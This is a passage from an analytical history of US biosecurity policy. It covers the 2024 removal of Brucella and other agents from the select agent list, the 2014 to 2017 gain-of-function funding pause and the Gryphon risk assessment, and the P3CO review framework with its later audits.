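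The near-unanimity of the comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because many came from researchers, registered laboratories, livestock associations and state veterinarians, who all stood to gain from removing *Brucella* from the list. People who would benefit from tighter security had little reason to follow a notice about cattle bacteria. But biosecurity specialists do read these notices, and none seems to have made a serious case for keeping *Brucella* listed.

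The evidence was also old. CDC quoted a review from 2006, 18 years before the removal, in which Pappas and colleagues judged that *Brucella*'s place among bioterrorism agents was "mainly of historical significance". The evidence can explain why the agencies chose *Brucella*, but not why they acted in 2024. The timing probably had more to do with years of requests from people who worked with *Brucella* and a rulemaking process that is slow for any subject.

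### What else changed in December 2024

One comment supported removing African horse sickness virus from the list, and one opposed it. The virus kills a high proportion of infected horses and is carried by midges. The opponent pointed out that suitable insects are widespread in the United States, that no vaccine is available there, and that obtaining the right one from abroad could take months. APHIS answered that the list is meant for agents likely to be used as weapons, and that this virus would be hard to spread deliberately because it needs both an infected source and the insects. It also cited its emergency plans and the foreign vaccines. This answer is reasonable for terrorism but less reassuring for an accidental escape, since the insects are already in the United States.

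Only one comment addressed the crop pathogen, *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, and it supported removal. It grows only on living host plants and needs particular weather to infect them, so APHIS judged that producing and spreading it in quantity would be very difficult.

The rules exempt small amounts of a toxin, and CDC raised the exclusion limit for the listed conotoxins, which are poisons from cone snails, from 100 to 200 milligrams. It relied on Department of Homeland Security models of attacks that released various toxins into air or food, which suggested that conotoxins were about as lethal as toxins with much higher limits. Here the evidence came from a security agency with no stake in conotoxin research, and only four registered organisations worked with these toxins.

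CDC moved Nipah virus to Tier 1 although nine of the ten commenters objected. Eight of them said CDC had not shown why Nipah deserved this more than other pathogens in the highest risk group. CDC cited its spread between people, its lasting effects on the brain and its fatality rate of 40 to 100 percent. The decision shows that CDC will overrule the laboratories, but this was an easy case because all eight organisations registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents and expected no extra cost.

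CDC also kept the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin in Tier 1, even though it agreed that they did not meet the standard on their own. It had proposed moving the bacteria out of Tier 1 and keeping the toxin in. Nine of 14 comments supported this, but others warned that laboratories would struggle to apply different rules to the bacteria and the toxin. Three people asked CDC to remove the remaining regulated type of monkeypox virus from the select agent list, but CDC declined because it wanted more data.

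### What applies to a delisted agent

Removal from the list ends the select agent controls, but other rules still apply. For *Brucella* the change looks like this:

| Control | While listed | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and inspection | Required | No longer required |
| FBI check on staff | Required | No longer required |
| Moving the bacteria | The programme approves each transfer | APHIS movement permit; new permits cost $150 |
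| Containment | Programme inspectors check it | Federal guidance still recommends biosafety level 3 |
| Theft, loss or exposure in a laboratory | Immediate report to the programme | No report to the programme |
| Outbreaks in livestock | Reportable to animal health authorities | Unchanged |

The containment recommendation is the weakest of these. Registered laboratories told CDC that they had no objection to continuing at biosafety level 3, and most will presumably do so. But a company with no federal money doesn't have to follow the recommendation. Institutions funded by NIH must also follow the Guidelines if they modify the bacteria, and NIH's August 2026 draft would require them to report exposures to unmodified *Brucella* as well.

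Only three organisations had registered solely for *Brucella*. The other 109 remain registered for other agents, so inspectors will still visit them but will no longer check their *Brucella*.

### The postponed half

The January 2024 proposals had included new duties alongside the removals. Laboratories at biosafety level 3 would have had to verify that their facilities worked as designed, and other new provisions covered decontaminating waste water and reporting agents found in unexpected places. APHIS reports that most commenters favored the changes to the list but raised legal, practical and policy objections to many of the other provisions.

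The agencies then finalised the list in December 2024, which CDC said would avoid unnecessary delay, and left the rest of the package for later. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* described the safety and security provisions as "still in progress and under deliberation". The Federal Register's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda, Spring 2025* (2025) nevertheless lists APHIS's review among completed actions.

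This sequence is the best evidence that organised interests shaped the outcome. The agencies met their schedule for the part that the regulated laboratories wanted and postponed the part that the laboratories disliked. They may have done so only because uncontroversial rules are quicker to finish. But if agencies always finish those first, and the main commenters are the people they regulate, they will usually loosen rules before tightening them.

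On 8 September 2026, CDC took up one of the postponed subjects when it asked for comments on a standard form for reporting discovered agents. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, an account of the notice, describes the form as a way to close a critical gap in national biosecurity. The gap is real, because nobody can inspect a freezer that isn't registered, but a form is a modest step.

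### Whether the list keeps shrinking

The list had about 80 entries before the 2012 revision and 68 at the end of 2024. The five removals in January 2025 brought it to 63. Nearly all of the decline happened in these two rounds of removals. Between them, the agencies removed nothing and added two agents. Tier 1 has only grown, from 13 entries at its creation to 15.

The number of registered organisations has fallen more consistently:

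| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 291 in 2015 | 230 in 2024 |
| Approved transfers | 463 in 2015 | 231 in 2024 |
| Inspections | 197 in 2023 | 196 in 2024 |

Removals from the list can't explain this decline, because the list was growing slightly at the time. Over the decade 105 organisations withdrew, and the three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. The cost of compliance may have led some organisations to withdraw. Having fewer places hold dangerous pathogens improves security, but researchers could equally read the decline as evidence that the rules drive people out of the field.

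The 2002 act had an even larger effect at the start. *Sweeping controls on select agents*, in The Scientist, reported that safety experts had expected the new rules to cover 200 to 250 laboratories, but a federal count found 1,653 that held listed agents or toxins. That count was of laboratories and the later figures are of whole organisations, so they aren't directly comparable. Even so, many laboratories must have destroyed or given away their stocks.

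Reports of accidents have gone up. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) counted 83 reports of all kinds between February 2003 and December 2006. In 2024 alone, registered organisations reported 83 releases, and unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories, reported another 190. There were also nine reported losses, most of them bookkeeping errors, and no thefts. None of the 2024 releases made anyone ill. The increase probably comes more from better reporting than from worse practice, although the totals alone aren't enough to be sure.

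According to the programme, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill since 2003 because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. That record doesn't include workers who fell ill and recovered, like the one at Texas A&M. Effective rules could explain the record, but so could a danger that was small to begin with.

Inspections seem to have fallen in 2025, though no one had decided to relax the select agent rules. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports that year, seven of them for visits made in 2024, and 12 visits from December were still awaiting reports. That implies about 169 inspections, roughly 14 percent fewer than the year before. The likeliest reason is that Congress let funding lapse from 1 October to 12 November, which limited the programme's work for 43 days.

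### Concentrating effort or relieving researchers

Supporters of a shorter list say that inspectors have limited time and should spend it on the worst agents. The 2012 revision fits that argument because it removed some agents while creating Tier 1, but the 2024 removals fit it poorly. Judging by its figures, CDC would save about $35,000 in reviews and inspections from three organisations leaving, which is too little to pay for much extra attention to Nipah or smallpox.

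The agencies' stronger argument was that removing five agents from the list should let more laboratories study vaccines and treatments (APHIS, 2024). APHIS acknowledged that the select agent rules had kept the public safe while limiting this research. More research is a good reason to loosen the rules for a disease that circulates in American wildlife and that doctors can treat, because it might prevent more illness than the controls did.

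Congress added research burden to the agricultural criteria in 2018, 17 years after the anthrax letters. A sceptic could object that the burden was just as heavy in 2002, when nobody would have accepted it as a reason. But legislators had not simply lost interest in laboratory safety, since in December 2022 they amended the health department's statute so that safeguards must address accidental release, theft and loss as well as terrorism, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

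The agencies' choice of agents to remove is also evidence against a general retreat from oversight. In the 2020 review they considered removing the bacteria that cause Q fever and typhus, the weakened anthrax strain and Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, but kept all four. If they had chosen agents for laboratories' convenience, the weakened anthrax strain would have been an obvious one to remove, because it ranked just behind the *Brucella* species among the agents most often registered with CDC.

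The select agent list can also leave out dangerous agents. One commenter asked why it omits H2N2 influenza, which caused the 1957 pandemic and to which most younger people have no immunity. CDC did not add it. Another commenter wanted to replace the list with a risk-based system that could cover engineered or unknown agents, but CDC answered that the statute requires a list. Debates over removing agents can distract from those that were never listed. The policies on gain-of-function research tried to address part of this problem by regulating experiments as well as organisms.

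CDC conceded that it could not measure, until the rule was in force, whether removal would make *Brucella* more likely to be stolen, lost or released. But the same rule ended the duty to report those events to the programme, so the programme's incident totals may now fall just because it no longer counts *Brucella*. In 2024 laboratories reported identifying the three species 240 times in samples from patients, animals and elsewhere. The select agent rules no longer require those reports either. NIH created a similar difficulty in 1980 and 1981, when it relaxed the recombinant DNA rules and also gave up its records of the experiments.

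## 2011 to 2017: gain-of-function research is paused and resumed

The select agent rules mainly control who may hold a dangerous pathogen and have much less to do with whether anyone should make a more dangerous one. That question became a public dispute in 2011, when two NIH-funded research groups revealed that they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it by then had died.

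### The H5N1 papers and the researchers' moratorium

The first argument was about whether the journals should publish the two papers. The government put the question to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises it on research that could be misused. The board initially wanted the methods left out, but NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) reports that redaction ran into legal and logistical barriers. The researchers then presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and revised their manuscripts. The health department called the board into a closed session on 29 and 30 March to review the new versions (NSABB, 2012). The board recommended publishing them in full, and both papers came out that June.

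On the first day of that session, the government also issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could readily use to cause serious harm. The policy required funding agencies to look for such research among the projects they supported.

In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary moratorium on some of their work, as molecular biologists had before Asilomar. It was supposed to last 60 days but went on for more than a year, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017).

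Soon after the temporary halt ended, the health department introduced a review procedure for new proposals. Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Releases Framework for Funding H5N1 Research* (2013) reports that NIH director Francis Collins announced the procedure on 21 February 2013. It applied to research expected to produce H5N1 viruses that mammals could pass to one another through the air, and the department later extended it to H7N9, another bird flu. According to Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013), officials would consider a proposal's scientific and public health benefits, its risks and the precautions it needed. In 2017 the government would again replace a temporary halt with case-by-case review, this time on a larger scale.

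### The accidents of 2014

After the papers were published, specialists continued to argue about whether anyone should repeat such work. In June 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Alison Galvani of Yale replied to Fouchier and Kawaoka in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*. They argued that there were safer and better ways to study how flu spreads than making more contagious viruses.

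That summer, federal laboratories had a series of accidents. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* links the pause to a CDC incident that may have exposed as many as 75 staff to anthrax. CDC also disclosed that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and in July workers found the forgotten smallpox vials on NIH's campus.

None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, so they gave officials no new information about that research itself. They were linked to it by a reasonable inference about human error: if staff at the country's leading public health laboratory could mishandle anthrax, which rarely spreads between people, somebody could also mishandle a virus designed to spread.

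Scientists organised on both sides of the debate over gain-of-function research, and Wolinetz (2020) quotes statements from two groups in slides for a talk, *Dual Use and Gain-of-Function Research Oversight Policy*. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science answered that microbiologists cannot avoid working with dangerous pathogens, and that safe facilities and trained staff protect the public better than limits on types of experiment.

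When the pause was announced, the public was frightened of Ebola rather than gain-of-function research. KFF's *U.S. Government Temporarily Suspends New Funding For 'Gain-Of-Function' Research On Infectious Diseases* quotes a *Nature* report that the announcement came amid alarm over two Texas health workers who had caught the virus. Officials denied any connection between the pause and the outbreak. The outbreak could support either side of the debate, because it showed what a deadly contagious virus can do but was also cited as a reason to study dangerous pathogens at the NSABB's first meeting on the pause (NSABB, 2014).

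### What the pause stopped

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced the pause. Under the policy (U.S. Government, 2014), agencies would release no new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. MERS, or Middle East respiratory syndrome, is a disease caused by a relative of the SARS virus. Researchers could still study and test natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

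The government announced the pause as temporary. It would last until a deliberative process led to "a new USG gain-of-function research policy", and officials would then declare it over. They allowed six months for the deliberation and three for writing the policy. But they set no expiry date, so the pause continued when they missed that schedule, and it lasted 38 months in total.

The moratorium was only partial. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) states that the agency withheld new and continuation funding but still accepted applications for the affected research and told peer reviewers not to mark them down. According to the U.S. Government's answers to common questions (2014), ongoing work under contract had stopped, but researchers with current grants and private laboratories were only asked to stop.

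NIH first identified 18 projects that might be covered. Collins later put the number at 21, of which 10 eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The first exemptions came before anyone had assessed the risks. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, from December 2015, officials had loosened the pause a year earlier for a few studies, some of them on MERS and influenza.

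Nearly half the projects qualified as urgently necessary, either because officials were generous or because the pause had covered work that few people wanted to stop. The second explanation seems likelier for at least some of the MERS research, because the later risk and benefit assessment found that certain coronavirus experiments were critical for creating animal models of human disease.

The pause may also have stopped work it did not cover. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall criticized the "vagueness and costs" of the pause in the title of a comment they submitted in November 2014, printed in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022). Ryan Ritterson, who worked on the risk assessment, told the board in 2016 that many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might cover it. Nobody counted these cases. The pause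 was formally narrow, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it affected only a small portion of federal research.

### The risk and benefit assessment

The Cambridge Working Group had asked for a quantitative assessment, and the government commissioned one. NSABB (2015) set out what the assessment should cover in a framework the board approved unanimously that May. NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, $1.1 million for the 1,001-page study. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists its four parts: laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits.

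Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, summarises the work he led. For accidents, the team calculated risk as the product of three quantities:

1. The first was the chance that an infection occurs outside containment. The team estimated this with fault trees, which trace how separate failures, such as a spill and a torn glove, combine into an accident.
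2. Next came the chance that the infection starts an outbreak that escapes local control. For this the team used a branching process, a model in which each case infects a random number of others, so that many chains of infection die out by luck.
3. The last was the number of people who would fall ill or die in a global outbreak, which the team took from standard epidemic models.

Many of the inputs were uncertain, so the team ran the accident model repeatedly with values drawn from plausible ranges. It then compared each modified virus with its natural version, so the results were mostly relative. They showed how much a new property would add to the risk of research laboratories were already doing.

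Most modifications added little risk. The exception was a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected, which would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits posed less risk than the natural 1918 influenza virus, which laboratories were already allowed to study. For bird flu, which does not spread well between people, only greater transmissibility added much risk. Casagrande also warned that nobody can use a result in ferrets to predict what would happen in human cities.

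Gryphon also found that someone who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than a laboratory worker infected by accident, because laboratories monitor their staff and can isolate them. It estimated that one such attack every 50 to 200 years would pose as much risk as accidents. Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much consideration as safety.

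Gryphon found no good substitute for some of the research. The board thought the clearest case was making seasonal flu vaccine strains grow better. Few benefits of altering pandemic flu strains were unique to that work. The dispute had started over the claim that modified bird flu viruses help officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. That claim remained contested, and the full value of using the viruses this way depended on other scientific advances.

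### How often a laboratory might start a pandemic

Gryphon attempted an absolute estimate of risk in only one part of the report, although relative risks alone do not show how serious a danger is. It knew of no laboratory-acquired infections at about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, so it assumed that three had occurred unnoticed. On that assumption, an accident would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

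Three infections in 20 years is 0.15 a year. Gryphon estimated that an infection with seasonal flu has about a 2 percent chance of starting a local outbreak, and that such an outbreak has about a 20 percent chance of becoming a pandemic, so each infection has about a 0.4 percent chance of causing a pandemic. At 0.15 infections a year, that gives one pandemic in roughly 1,700 years, which is within Gryphon's range. The result is proportional to the assumed number of infections, so 30 instead of three would give one pandemic in about 170 years.

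Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought this way of presenting the result made the research look safer than it was. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used Gryphon's own figures to estimate deaths from research on bird flu strains that spread through the air:

| Step | Klotz's figure |
|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory per year, seasonal flu | 3 in 2,000, or 0.0015 |
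| Adjusted for the stricter precautions of a SARS laboratory | × 0.03 |
| Chance that an infection leads to a pandemic | × 0.004 |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year | about 1 in 5.6 million |
| Deaths in a pandemic that infects a quarter of humanity and kills 5 percent of those infected | about 90 million |
| Expected deaths per laboratory per year | about 16 |

Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with 16 expected deaths a year. He also thought the true number could be 50 times higher, because one infected worker could start a pandemic without first causing a separate local outbreak.

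The calculation shows why a tiny probability isn't enough to dismiss a risk when the possible harm is enormous. But the figure of 16 is only as reliable as its inputs. The chance of spread is taken from seasonal flu, and the estimate assumes that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among people and keep a 5 percent death rate. Expected deaths would fall to almost zero if the modified virus spread poorly in people, and would rise if its death rate were far above 5 percent. The figure also leaves out any lives the research might save.

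Klotz's objections to the data are harder to answer. Flu researchers also catch flu outside the laboratory, so a laboratory infection would probably be mistaken for an ordinary one. He complained that the chapter on accidents gave no references for many of its figures and left out CDC's record of accidents with select agents and the incidents of 2014. Gryphon had also filled gaps in the literature on laboratory practice by interviewing people who did the work, reasoning that only they knew the details. This was probably unavoidable, but the people interviewed had an interest in the result.

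The board accepted much of this. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working-group draft that the full board adopted with minor edits, praises the assessment as thorough but lists its weaknesses. The 1918 virus was so dangerous that using it as the baseline for pandemic flu made other risks look small. A twofold difference in risk could be noise. A large relative increase might matter little if the starting risk was tiny, and nobody knew the starting risk. Gryphon also had not estimated how likely the benefits were, so the board could not compare them directly with the risks.

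Gryphon's study narrowed the list of experiments worth worrying about, but it did not find that those remaining on the list were safe. In 1980, by contrast, NIH had evidence from tests of whether a particular organism, E. coli K-12, could do the feared harm.

### The board's recommendations

Alongside the assessment, NIH commissioned an ethical analysis from the philosopher Michael Selgelid, and the National Academies held two public symposia. The NSABB voted unanimously to finalise its recommendations on 24 May 2016, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*.

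The board decided that most gain-of-function studies needed no additional oversight. It was concerned only about research likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It found that existing policies did not cover all such research, and recommended that proposals for it go through an extra review before funding and satisfy eight principles. The board acknowledged that some studies should not be done because their benefits could not justify their risks, but it chose not to list banned experiments.

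The board also wanted oversight to change as knowledge improved, and members compared this with how NIH had revised its recombinant DNA rules. The comparison is imperfect because the K-12 rules could follow evidence that people were collecting, whereas records of laboratory accidents were so poor that Gryphon had to guess. The board suggested that the government consider a system for collecting and analysing data on such incidents.

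Its most ambitious recommendation was to find ways to oversee dangerous research regardless of who funded it. Members thought it inconsistent to treat an experiment as a possible source of a pandemic but regulate it only when the government paid for it.

### From guidance to framework

On 9 January 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). An agency could end the pause by adopting a review process that met the guidance's conditions. The guidance was not binding, but an agency that ignored it would remain under the pause.

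OSTP kept most of the board's plan but softened several parts. The board had wanted reviewers to judge, on scientific evidence, that the proposed pathogen could arise naturally, but OSTP asked only whether it was "a credible source of a potential future human pandemic". OSTP also replaced the requirement that the research have a high impact on its field with a requirement that it be scientifically sound. It left officials to consider later whether to extend oversight to private research. Within a year of adoption, OSTP planned to evaluate how the reviews affected research and how to involve the public, but the guidance did not provide for collecting the accident data that the board had suggested.

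OSTP also made a change in the opposite direction. The board had expected researchers to share their results broadly, but OSTP asked them to communicate results "responsibly", which left room to withhold dangerous details.

The health department (HHS) took another eleven months to act. On 19 December 2017, under President Trump, it issued its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), known as the P3CO framework. The same day, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause at NIH.

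Suppose a virologist then applied for NIH funding to make a bird flu virus more transmissible. Peer reviewers would score the science and could flag the proposal, but the flag would not affect the score. If NIH wanted to fund it, programme staff would decide whether it was likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, they would have to refer it to a department-level group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, security, law and ethics. The group would apply eight criteria, including whether the potential benefits justified the potential risks and whether a safer method could answer the question equally well. If the proposal failed any of them, the group would have to advise against funding it. NIH would then decide whether to fund it.

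### The pause and the framework compared

| | Pause, October 2014 | P3CO framework, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any pathogen |
| Research covered | Work likely to make the virus more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | Work likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that is probably both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people |
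| Consequence | No new federal money | Extra review before funding |
| Outside the scope | Testing natural viruses, unless likely to enhance them | Natural pathogens; surveillance; vaccine development |
| Exemptions | Agency head may exempt urgent work | HHS and OSTP, after consulting other departments, may release a pathogen from review on new evidence |
| Who decides | The funding agency decides what is covered; its head grants exemptions | The funding agency decides what to refer; an HHS group advises; the funding agency decides |
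| What is published | No duty to list paused or exempted projects | Funding decisions go to HHS and OSTP; no duty to publish the reviews |
| Private research | Asked to stop voluntarily | Not covered |
| End | When the government adopts a new policy | No end date; HHS re-evaluates the process periodically |

The framework covered more kinds of pathogen than the pause had, but it set a stricter test for how dangerous a pathogen had to be. A project to make a mild flu virus somewhat more transmissible in mice might have fallen under the pause, but it would need review under the framework only if the resulting virus was likely both to spread easily among people and to make them seriously ill. The framework also covered projects to turn other kinds of virus into a pandemic threat, which the pause had not.

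Both arrangements left the first decision with the agency that wanted to fund the work. OSTP had encouraged agencies to put reviews in offices that did not answer to the head of the funding body, and the HHS group met that standard. But the group could review only what NIH sent it, and programme officers could apply the word "likely" very differently to the same proposal, depending on how cautious they were.

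Public disclosure was weak throughout. OSTP wanted as much transparency as possible about funded projects, and HHS later put links to them on a website, but the framework gave outsiders no right to see a review or learn who had conducted it. In 2026, Congress's audit office, GAO, found that HHS still did not always share key information about these reviews with the public.

### Supporters and critics in December 2017

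Collins played down the change, calling the framework "just a way of regularizing the process", because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. Researchers whose work had stopped were relieved. Fouchier hoped to resubmit proposals approved before 2014. Matthew Frieman, who studied SARS and MERS at the University of Maryland, told NPR that people working on those viruses had faced much uncertainty.

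The scientific case for resuming the research was that flu viruses evolve whether or not anyone studies them. Stanley, who chaired the NSABB, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist" and feared that the moratorium had delayed vital work. Researchers who know which changes make a virus dangerous may recognise them sooner in a sample from a poultry farm. Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall argued that gain-of-function experiments had already yielded important information unavailable from any other source. They also thought improved precautions had made accidents less likely.

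Critics doubted that the knowledge was so useful. Lipsitch said the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic, and wanted the ban extended to privately funded research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the framework did not explicitly require benefits to outweigh risks. It required only that the risks be "justified" compared with the benefits, a standard that a lenient reviewer could interpret very loosely.

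In comments to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but pointed to a flaw in the test of safer alternatives. Anyone who asks whether one particular strain can easily become transmissible can say truthfully that only the dangerous experiment will answer with certainty. A proposal could therefore pass the test by asking a narrow enough question. In Lipsitch's view that question wasn't worth much either, because every natural strain is different. This seems to me the most serious objection to the text

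Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, approved of the department-level review but worried about the exclusion for surveillance. Calling an experiment surveillance does not make the resulting virus safer. Michael Osterholm, a former NSABB member at the University of Minnesota, believed the work could be done safely but was concerned that the framework did not specify which results should be public, which should go only to people who needed them, and which should be classified.

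### Rollback or planned exchange

Lifting the pause was both a rollback of oversight and a planned replacement of the pause with a new policy. Researchers could again receive federal money for work that had been ineligible without an exemption, and some of that work no longer needed special review at all. But the government had said on the first day of the pause that a new policy would end it, and kept the pause in place until that policy existed.

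Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Before October 2014, the health department had a special funding review for two kinds of bird flu. After December 2017, it had one for any enhanced pathogen that met the definition. Comparing those dates suggests that oversight expanded, but anyone who thought the pause should have been permanent would see it as having shrunk. The promise also required only a policy, not a strict one, so keeping it does not address Lipsitch's or Ebright's criticisms.

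The policy's exclusion for vaccine strains and its focus on pathogens that are both transmissible and virulent closely follow Gryphon's findings. But Gryphon had ranked the most dangerous combination of traits as riskier than every known natural strain, so evidence of low risk cannot explain why research on it became eligible for funding again. That decision rested on a judgement that the research might be worth the risk if reviewers were careful.

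The influence of organised interests is harder to assess. Researchers wanted the pause lifted, and NIH, which funded them, also administered the NSABB and managed the whole deliberation. The arrangement resembles the one Wright criticised in the 1970s. But before the deliberation began, the government had promised to replace the pause, and scientists who opposed the experiments took part in the deliberation. Organised interests may have influenced the contents of the framework more than the decision to have one.

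Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories, hearings or opinion polls that would show whether attention to gain-of-function research faded between 2014 and 2017. There is not even a rough list of hearings like Johnson's for recombinant DNA. Wolinetz's slides describe the lifting of the pause as "widely covered" and record eight public meetings, about 100 invited speakers and about 50 public commenters during the deliberation. Those figures show that specialists stayed involved, but not whether the wider public did. If attention did fall, it did not end the pause early. The process overran its one-year target by more than two years, which kept the restriction in force for that time.

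Inglesby would have preferred to see the framework working before the government ended the moratorium. NIH could have put the first few proposals through the new review during the pause and published how the reviewers reached their decisions. This would have extended the three-year wait for the 11 projects without exemptions, but it would also have shown whether reviewers could reject a proposal while the pause still served as a safeguard.

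## 2018 to 2026: from a little-used review to a funding ban

The P3CO framework affected very little research. In its first five years, the health department reviewed three proposals under it, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the framework did not fully meet a five-part test that the audit office uses wherever accidents are rare but can do great harm, as in nuclear safety. Under that test, overseers should be able to carry out reviews, share key information with the people affected, have enough technical experts, be independent of those they oversee, and have the authority to enforce the rules.

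The review's main weakness was how proposals reached it. Agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, but the health department had never set a standard for what that meant. Mary Denigan-Macauley, who directs GAO's work on public health, said that without a consistent definition "we don't have assurance that they're seeing all of them". U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* quotes her and goes further, taking the low number of referrals as a sign that NIH was referring too few projects. The group campaigns on this issue, and the number alone does not prove that NIH held back projects it should have referred.

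GAO also recommended that the department disclose who took part in the reviews and their expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the department had still not acted on this recommendation or the one about a standard for referrals. Officials had some excuse, because from May 2024 they expected a new policy to replace the framework. But agencies had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO had made over the previous decade on the safety and security of pathogen research, so they could act on such advice.

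In a separate audit, the health department's inspector general told NIH to improve its oversight of research with potential pandemic pathogens (Fera 2023, *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*).

### Whether weak use is a form of rollback

NIH had identified 21 projects that the 2014 pause might cover, so three reviews in five years looks like a steep drop. The framework's stricter test of how dangerous a pathogen had to be explains part of it. Some scientists may also have stopped proposing such work after waiting three years to resume it, or NIH may have let through proposals that it should have referred. Choosing between these explanations would require a list of the proposals that programme staff considered and decided not to refer, and the department does not seem to have published one.

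The framework was never as strong in practice as it looked on paper. That describes it more accurately than "rollback" does, because its use was low from the start and never fell. The drafters had left the key phrase undefined and given the first decision to the agency that wanted to fund the work, so the framework was weak even without later lobbying or a loss of public interest.

Because the review was little used, the December 2017 change looks like a bigger rollback now than it did at the time. Anyone who accepted the end of the pause because a careful review would replace it got less review than they had reason to expect.

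### COVID-19 and the dispute over its origin

The NSABB began discussing reforms in January 2020 but put them aside so that its members could concentrate on pandemic research, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times*. The board later returned to the subject under a formal charge to evaluate whether the framework was effective (NSABB, 2023).

By then the subject had become political. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals, and the dispute remains unresolved. The United States had funded studies in Wuhan that altered bat viruses. Those viruses were only distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, so those experiments are unlikely to have produced it. They still raised an awkward question about what American agencies were paying for abroad. A Senate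 subcommittee held a hearing on gain-of-function research in 2022, and House Republicans planned more hearings on the pandemic's origin. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) describe how politicians' questions intensified a debate already under way among scientists.

Tighter oversight can be triggered without a proven accident, as the moratorium of 1974 had already shown. Nobody could confirm or rule out that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident, and that possibility kept attention on research oversight for years. A confirmed accident would perhaps have held attention for less time, since an investigation would eventually have settled what happened.

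COVID-19 gave the board new evidence for wider oversight, regardless of where the virus came from. The virus killed a small fraction of the people it infected but spread so easily that it devastated the world. A framework that looked for pathogens both highly transmissible and highly virulent might therefore miss the next one like it. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in October that a draft from the board would extend reviews beyond pathogens with high fatality rates. In the January 2023 version, the board warned that overemphasis on high transmissibility and high virulence could lead reviewers to overlook some research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

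People outside government also pressed for change. The Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023) says that its authors and 29 other signatories had sent the board recommendations for stronger oversight in July 2022. Gain-of-function research had a standing group of critics who read every draft, whereas in the *Brucella* case nobody had organised on behalf of the people whom security rules protect. NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023) records that the board's final report went to the health secretary in March 2023.

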